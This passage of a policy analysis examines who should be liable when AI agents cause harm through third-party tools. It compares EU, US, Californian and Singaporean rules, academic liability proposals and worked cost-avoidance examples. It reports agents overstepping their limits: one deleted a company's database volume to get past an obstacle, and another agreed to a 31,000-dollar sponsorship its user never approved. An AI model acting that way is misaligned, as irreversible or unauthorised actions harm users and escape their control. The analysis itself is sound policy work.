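According to the National Law Review, claimants would have four years to sue, and the law would cover harm that occurred before its enactment if they sued afterwards. That could include the April 2026 deletion. BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

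### California's rule on autonomous AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The statute defines AI as a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs. An ordinary API follows fixed rules and infers nothing, so the statute does not cover a company that supplies only such an API. It would cover the hotplate's maker if the maker sold the hotplate with a built-in agent.

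The rule doesn't require anyone to disclose anything. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or present evidence that someone else was at fault, which could bring more attention to tool providers. If the car rental companies sued PocketOS, PocketOS could not use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but it could still point to the lack of a confirmation step in Railway's API.

### Federal proposals from 2026

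The newer federal proposals mostly concern the companies that make or run agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes a bill by Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. A tool provider would more often be the victim of such an incident than the defendant. Hawley had argued for the bill at a Senate hearing on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his position as at odds with the White House and much of the Republican Party.

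Earlier that month, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI firms a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. It could affect California's rule on autonomous AI, depending on its final wording. A House Democrat has also floated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

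### Singapore's guidance for deployers

Singapore's official guidance on agents mentions tool providers by name. The government announced it in Davos on 22 January 2026 and called it the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)). The second version, dated 20 May, draws on feedback from more than 60 companies.

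This version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), comes from the country's regulator for media and communications. Its diagram of the supply chain includes "Tooling providers e.g. MCP, APIs", but its advice is for organisations that deploy agents. These organisations remain accountable for what their agents do. They should:

- settle responsibilities for security, performance and data protection in their contracts with outside suppliers, including those that host tools
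- require suppliers to disclose what their agents can do and how they handle data
- ask for features such as scoped API keys, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls
- require a person's approval for irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data or making payments
- rely on access controls rather than instructions in a prompt where possible

The framework advises deployers to consider another supplier or give the agent less to do if a supplier lacks the security features. A deployer following this advice would have asked Railway for a token limited to web domains and learned that it did not exist. The framework therefore puts commercial pressure on tool providers without giving them any duties. It doesn't specifically tell deployers to ask about a tool's hazards, such as whether a deletion also affects backups.

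The framework includes an example from Dayos, a software company that let an agent handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how much damage a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles password resets on its own, and these belong to a group that makes up 60 percent of requests. It does not touch production systems or security settings. To sort requests this way, a deployer has to know which of a tool's commands are reversible, and often only the tool provider can supply that information.

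### The instruments compared

Of these instruments, only the Cyber Resilience Act will require tool providers to warn users directly, and it covers only cybersecurity risks. The AI LEAD Act would go much further if it passed.

| Instrument | Does it cover a company that supplies only a tool? | What must the company disclose? | To whom? | What follows from a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 25(4), from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if the tool is part of a high-risk AI system and not open source | Whatever the system provider needs to comply | The system provider | No specific fine in the 2024 text, but possibly a contract claim |
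| Cyber Resilience Act, user information from December 2027 | Yes for devices and installed software, but generally not for a cloud service alone | Intended purpose, secure use and foreseeable cybersecurity risks | Users | Orders to correct the breach, and fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of turnover |
| AI Liability Directive, withdrawn in 2025 | Possibly, for the presumption of causation | Nothing, since the disclosure rule covered only high-risk AI systems | Nobody | A court could have presumed causation if the company had breached a duty under another law |
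| AI LEAD Act, a bill in committee when last reported | Probably, on its wording | Foreseeable risks and how to use the product safely | The ordinary user | Damages, court orders and civil penalties |
| California's AB 316, in force | No, unless the company also developed, modified or used AI | Nothing | Nobody | A covered defendant cannot blame the AI's autonomy |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill on agents | Apparently not | No disclosure duty reported | Nobody | Criminal and civil liability for developers and operators of agents |
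| Singapore's framework, voluntary | It names tool providers but advises deployers | Nothing, unless a deployer asks | The deployer | No legal penalty, but deployers may go elsewhere |

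## Proposals for dividing liability, and who can prevent harm most cheaply

Current laws and bills mostly do not address companies that supply only a tool. A legislature that wanted to include them would have to decide how much liability they should bear for damage an agent causes. Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 for dividing liability for AI agents focus on developers and users. None imposes a general duty to warn on tool providers, but each would change what a provider has to do.

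### Who answers for a step the user never chose

An agent can choose a harmful way to reach a harmless goal. Yao discusses a case that the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman told the organisers he could not pay for the sponsorship, and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

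Under Yao's framework, a court would read the agent's log to determine how the user and the agent had planned the harmful step. If the user controlled the agent throughout, as with a search engine, ordinary product liability applies, including liability for failure to warn. If the user set the goal and the agent chose the means, the agent resembles an independent contractor, whose methods the client is generally not liable for. Liability then falls on whoever built or set up the agent with such wide powers. If the agent replaced the user's goal with another, it resembles an employee who abandons the job for private business, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

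Heyneman would not automatically bear the loss, because he set the goal but the agent chose the means. Yao names the developer, the deployer and the tool provider as possible defendants if the tools let an agent agree to payments without a spending cap, limits on its authority or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to pay.

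The PocketOS deletion looks similar. The agent deleted the volume to get past an obstacle in its task, and nobody confirmed the deletion, which the API treated as final. By analogy, Railway could be liable alongside the companies behind the agent.

Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. An agent would have to ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show how certain it is of its advice, check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs. An agent can meet the standard only if the tools it uses identify irreversible calls, although the standard does not bind tool providers.

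Burgess starts from the opposite default, that an agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. This follows from the Downstream Principle, which makes the recipient of an offer responsible for accepting it. The principle comes from promise theory, which models systems whose parts act independently and can make promises only for themselves. Burgess even makes the agent responsible for rejecting a tool's false results. That seems too strict when only the provider could know the truth, such as whether a backup exists.

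A provider would still have to do its best to keep the promises it advertises. Railway had told customers they could undo volume deletions but hadn't mentioned that deletions through the API were an exception, so it arguably broke a promise. But this approach rewards providers for not saying whether customers can reverse a deletion, since they then have no promise to break.

### When a provider may turn an agent away

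Zhang and Xu divide liability among the company behind the agent, the platform on which the agent acts, the account holder who sends the agent, and an independent certifier that checks agents against safety standards. Of these, the platform most resembles a tool provider. They hold that responsibility should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk, but acknowledge that their economic model does not produce a single liability rule.

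The agent's company would be liable for actions outside the user's authority, unsafe automation, privacy breaches and missing logs. Account holders would be responsible for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings and confirmations. The certifier would be liable for grossly negligent or corrupt reviews.

Platforms would be liable for negligent authentication or interface security, but most of their other liabilities would concern denying agents access. A platform could not refuse a certified agent arbitrarily, favour its own agent on the pretext of security, or refuse access without recording a reason. It could suspend an agent in an emergency, but only for a limited time. In less urgent cases, the agent's company would get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a right of appeal.

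This scheme does not require platforms to declare hazards. But it assumes that someone gives warnings, because an account holder cannot knowingly override a warning that nobody gave. Zhang and Xu also want users to confirm high-risk actions separately, including deleting important data. It is unclear whether a delete command without confirmation would count as negligent interface security, because that term may cover only protection against intruders.

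### Penalties, immunity and insurance

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares three broader policies. The "stick" is ordinary liability, with some help for claimants. If an injury resulted from an agent's departure from published reliability methods or industry best practice, the court would presume that the developer was liable, but the developer could rebut the presumption. A similar rule for tool providers would encourage them to label destructive commands once such labeling became standard practice.

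Under the "carrot" approach, companies get immunity from some claims in return for audits or disclosure. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would protect AI developers from claims over errors made while licensed professionals use their systems, if the developers publish the systems' limitations and failure modes. A tool provider could get similar protection for declaring its usage limits and stop conditions.

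The "net" is a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault. The United States has such a fund for vaccine injuries, which has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. Tool providers might have to contribute to a fund for agents' mistakes. Haykel points out that too little data exists to set the contributions, and that the safest companies might leave a voluntary scheme. A fund could also pay victims first and then recover the money from the responsible company, as the US oil spill fund does.

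### Where the proposals conflict

| Proposal | Who would bear most losses | What it would ask of a tool provider |
|---|---|---|
| Yao | Often whoever built or set up the agent | Spending caps, limited authority or confirmation for high-risk actions |
| Zhang and Xu | The party best placed to control each risk | A secure interface, and good reasons for refusing certified agents |
| Burgess | The agent's owner or user | Keeping its advertised promises, fixing serious bugs and controlling access |
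| Haykel's stick | The developer, unless it can show good practice | Following published practice, if the rule covered tools |
| Haykel's carrot | The victim, as far as the immunity extends | Disclosure or audits |
| Haykel's net | The companies that pay into the fund | Contributions |

The proposals differ on what a user's consent covers. Burgess accepts terms of service as a transfer of risk even if the user agreed to them long ago. Yao argues that only an informed and specific waiver should count against the user, and that turning on an autonomous mode does not authorise every legally significant act.

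The proposals also differ on refusal. Burgess lets a tool refuse any request. Zhang and Xu would make a platform liable for refusing a certified agent without good reason, while Yao might make it liable for letting a harmful call through. A provider could usually satisfy both of these proposals by asking a person to confirm the call.

The widest disagreement is over who had control. Burgess emphasises that the user chose to use the agent and its tools, while Haykel emphasises that the developer designed the agent. Both are true, so control alone is not enough to decide who should pay.

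### The least-cost avoider and shared care

Economists ask instead which rule minimises the total cost of accidents and precautions. One answer is to place liability on the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, known as the least-cost avoider. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) credits the legal scholar Guido Calabresi with the first analytical study of how liability rules affect behaviour. In *Sistema de Responsabilidad Civil Extracontractual*, the Spanish version of *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Hirschoff used the idea of the "cheapest cost avoider" to argue for a form of strict liability.

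Suppose an accident would cause a loss of 100. The injurer can prevent it at a cost of 10, and the victim at a cost of 20. Either precaution is enough on its own, so only the injurer, whose precaution costs less, should take one.

Shavell warns that this model can mislead, because in most real accidents both sides should do something. In another of his examples the loss is again 100, but each precaution only makes the accident less likely:

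| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Victim only | 2 | 12% | 12 | 14 |
| Injurer only | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| Both | 5 | 6% | 6 | 11 |

The total is lowest when both take care. Without liability, the injurer takes no care, because a precaution would cost 3 and save the injurer nothing. If the injurer always has to pay in full, the victim has no financial reason to take care. A negligence rule leads both to take care if courts set the right standard. The injurer takes care in order to avoid liability, and the victim takes care because a careful injurer does not have to pay.

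Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply this reasoning to AI agents and include tool providers among the parties involved. They argue that when several parties can reduce a harm, exempting one of them from liability encourages that party to underinvest in prevention.

Haykel uses the least-cost test to favour holding developers liable, since they control an agent's design, training data and safety protocols. That makes sense for errors that come from the model, but the cheapest protection against an irreversible command may be to change the command, which only the tool provider can do.

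### An example with numbers

Suppose a database provider has 10,000 customers, and agents accidentally delete ten of their databases a year. Each deletion costs the customer $100,000, so the losses total $1 million a year. The provider can publish a declaration that deletion through its API is final, or it can add an undo window. Alternatively, each customer can spend $200 to review what its agents are able to delete.

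| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of losses prevented | Losses prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | $20,000 | 30% | $300,000 | $280,000 |
| Undo window | $150,000 | 90% | $900,000 | $750,000 |
| Customer review | $2,000,000 | 80% | $800,000 | −$1,200,000 |
| Declaration and undo window | $170,000 | 93% | $930,000 | $760,000 |

The last row assumes the two effects are independent. The declaration prevents 30 percent of the deletions, and customers use the undo window to reverse 90 percent of the rest, which leaves 7 percent of the losses (0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07).

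The undo window is the best single measure, so the provider is the least-cost avoider. The declaration costs $20,000 and is good value by itself, but it prevents only another $30,000 in losses once the undo window exists. The declaration would not be worth adding if it mainly prevented deletions that customers would have noticed and reversed anyway.

Customer review does badly because 10,000 customers pay for it and only ten would have lost data. At *c* dollars per customer, its net gain would be $800,000 − 10,000*c*, which equals the undo window's $750,000 when *c* is $5. That is about five minutes a year for an employee who costs $60 an hour. Below $5, review would be the better single measure. At $5, combining the two would bring a net gain of $780,000, more than either measure alone, as in Shavell's example of shared care.

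A $200 review can also be worth its cost if only the customers who need it carry it out. Suppose all ten deletions happen among the 1,000 customers that let agents manage live databases. If only those customers carry out reviews, the total cost falls to $200,000 and the net gain is $600,000. A declaration would help customers work out whether they need a review.

A deployer faces a similar choice about which of an agent's actions a person should approve. Darapaneni and colleagues write the expected cost per action as

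*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

In this model, *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* is the cost of reviewing one action, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and *β* measures how errors spread. When *h* is less than *c*, the total cost is lowest at *a* = (*c* − *h*) / (2*βh*), or at 1 if that is smaller. If *β* is 1.5 and the expected harm is 30 percent of the review cost, the total cost is lowest when 78 percent of actions go unreviewed. If the harm rises to 80 percent of the review cost, that share falls to 8 percent. The model is conceptual and nobody has estimated its values, but it shows why a deployer needs to know how much harm each command can do.

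The figures for the database provider are also invented, and the real effect of a declaration is unknown. The undo window would still be better than the declaration if it prevented more than 43 percent of losses. The hotplate's maker would instead have to compare an instruction with a physical control.

### What each liability rule would lead the provider to do

The undo window saves customers $900,000 a year, but the provider pays for it. The provider's incentive to build the window therefore depends on how much of that saving the liability rule passes on to it. The following table excludes any business the provider would lose after a deletion.

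| Rule | What the undo window saves the provider each year | Worth $150,000 to the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | Nothing | No |
| Liability capped at $2,400 per deletion | $21,600 | No |
| Full immunity for publishing a declaration | Nothing | No |
| Full liability for every deletion | $900,000 | Yes |
| Liability for negligence, if courts expect an undo window | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| A compensation fund with equal contributions from all providers | Almost nothing | No |
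| A fund with contributions based on each provider's record | Up to $900,000 | Yes |

Railway's enterprise agreement would set the $2,400 cap for a customer paying $200 a month. Under that cap, even the declaration would not be worthwhile for the provider, since it would cost $20,000 and save only $7,200. Customers would not act either, because a $200 review would reduce each customer's average loss of $100 a year by only $80. The deletions would therefore continue even though every party was acting sensibly.

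Under negligence, the provider owes nothing once it has the undo window, and customers bear the remaining $100,000 of losses. The provider then has no reason to add a declaration unless courts expect one. Shavell makes the same point about precautions that courts do not check, such as how often a driver looks in the mirror.

Customers could in principle solve the problem by choosing a safer provider, but only if they know that they need the undo window. It costs $15 per customer and prevents $90 in expected losses, so customers who know this should be willing to pay for it. PocketOS apparently did not know that API deletions bypassed the dashboard's safeguards. A declaration would also help customers compare providers before they sign up, and the 30 percent figure does not include that benefit.

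Concern for its reputation can also lead a provider to act without a lawsuit. Railway extended its undo window within days of Crane's widely read complaint. It had not done so after the earlier customer's less prominent loss, though it had little time to respond to that loss before Crane complained.

### Small and open-source providers

A duty to declare would burden small companies most, because writing a declaration costs about the same however many customers read it. In the example, the declaration prevents $30 in losses per customer, so it pays for itself only if the provider has at least 667 customers. For the undo window, the minimum is 1,667. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a study of European data protection law that found a similar pattern. The law reduced technology firms' profits by about 2.1 percent, and smaller firms bore a disproportionate share of the burden. The study did not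 measure the benefits to privacy.

However, small providers often have fewer commands to describe, and a standard format would reduce the cost further. If a declaration cost $2,000, it would pay for itself with 67 customers. Darapaneni and colleagues favour reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies, but a company's size is a poor guide to the danger of its tools, since a small company's hotplate can burn down a laboratory. It would be better to require declarations only for commands that can injure someone, damage property or permanently destroy data.

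Volunteers who publish open-source tools have a stronger objection, because they have no revenue to cover even $2,000 and may stop publishing. European law already exempts many of them. The exemption does little harm if a company runs the API behind a volunteer's server, but if no company is involved, the deployer may be the only party that can reasonably bear the risk.

### Providers that never invited agents

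Some providers built their APIs for ordinary scripts and never encouraged anyone to connect an agent. Burgess places most of the responsibility in these cases on the agent's owner, who chose the tool. The least-cost test gives less weight to whether the provider invited the agent, because the provider can still state at lower cost than anyone else that deletions cannot be undone. That statement is equally true for scripts and agents, so the provider does not have to study how language models behave to make it.

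The objection is stronger against expensive duties. Even Zhang and Xu, who want to protect agents' access, would not require platforms to offer unrestricted APIs or redesign their systems for agents. If an agent uses a shop's website through a browser, the shop may have no tool description in which to put a warning, and it would be unreasonable to make the shop write one. A provider that does not want agents to use its tool can say so, which gives customers a clear limit on its use.

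### Careless deployers

PocketOS kept a powerful token in a file where its agent could find it. If providers always paid for such losses, deployers would have less reason to protect their credentials. American courts can consider a claimant's carelessness, but the result depends heavily on the state.

Haykel counts five jurisdictions in which a claimant who is even 1 percent at fault recovers nothing. Another 12 states reduce compensation in proportion to the claimant's fault, however large. Another 33 states also reduce it in proportion, but the claimant gets nothing once their fault reaches a limit, which is 50 percent in ten of these states and 51 percent in 23. If a jury found the deployer and the provider equally at fault for a deletion that caused a $100,000 loss, the deployer would get $50,000 in 35 states and nothing in 15 jurisdictions.

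Haykel worries that AI developers could often avoid paying by attributing half the fault to users. Tool providers could do the same. A declaration would make the division of fault easier to judge, because it would describe what a careful deployer should do. A deployer that ignored clear advice to use a staging-only token would deserve a larger share of the fault, while a provider that never mentioned the risk would have a weaker case for blaming the deployer. A laboratory's carelessness should not leave a burned chemist without compensation, since the chemist may have had no part in setting up the agent.

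### Blocking agents to avoid liability

Providers that have to pay for agents' mistakes may block agents, and some blocking would be desirable. Shavell distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Under strict liability, people consider the full cost of accidents in both decisions. Under negligence, people who take reasonable care do not pay for the accidents that still happen, so they may do too much of a dangerous activity. A hotplate maker that blocks remote heating until the laboratory connects a hood sensor is sensibly limiting a dangerous activity.

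But a provider does not receive all the benefits its customers get from agents, so if it had to bear all the losses, it might block agents whose benefits exceed their risks. To prevent this, Zhang and Xu would make platforms liable for refusing certified agents without good reason. That requires a trustworthy certifier, and they acknowledge that platforms or established agent companies could gain control of certification and that strict standards could keep out new competitors.

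A duty limited to declaring hazards would give providers less reason to block agents. The provider in the example could comply for $20,000 a year, while full liability would expose it to $1 million in losses. Blocking can also make agents less safe. An agent that cannot use the official interface may log in with the customer's password or write its own web requests, and then it receives none of the provider's labels.

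### Disclosure as a shield

A provider might treat a declaration as permission to leave a dangerous tool unchanged. Suppose the law gave full immunity to any provider that published one. The database provider would spend $20,000 on the declaration and do nothing more, leaving $700,000 in losses a year. An undo window would prevent $630,000 of those losses for $150,000, but the provider would save nothing by building it.

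Haykel raises a similar concern about immunity for AI developers, because standards for disclosure are still immature and private auditors that need developers' business might compete by being lenient. Haykel suggests three narrower protections: immunity only for certain uses, a cap on damages, or immunity only from claims by contracting parties, so that outsiders could still sue.

A liability cap would have to be high enough to make prevention worthwhile for the provider. After the declaration, the provider's customers still suffer seven deletions a year, and an undo window would reverse an average of 6.3 of them. Building the window would save the provider money only if each deletion cost the provider more than about $24,000, ten times the cap in the earlier calculation. Immunity limited to customers' claims would preserve the chemist's claim against the hotplate's maker, but it would do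 little to encourage a database provider to improve, because most of the people who lose data are its customers.

Without immunity, a declaration could defeat a claim that the provider failed to warn. The provider could still be liable for not building the undo window, because a warning does not replace a reasonable design.
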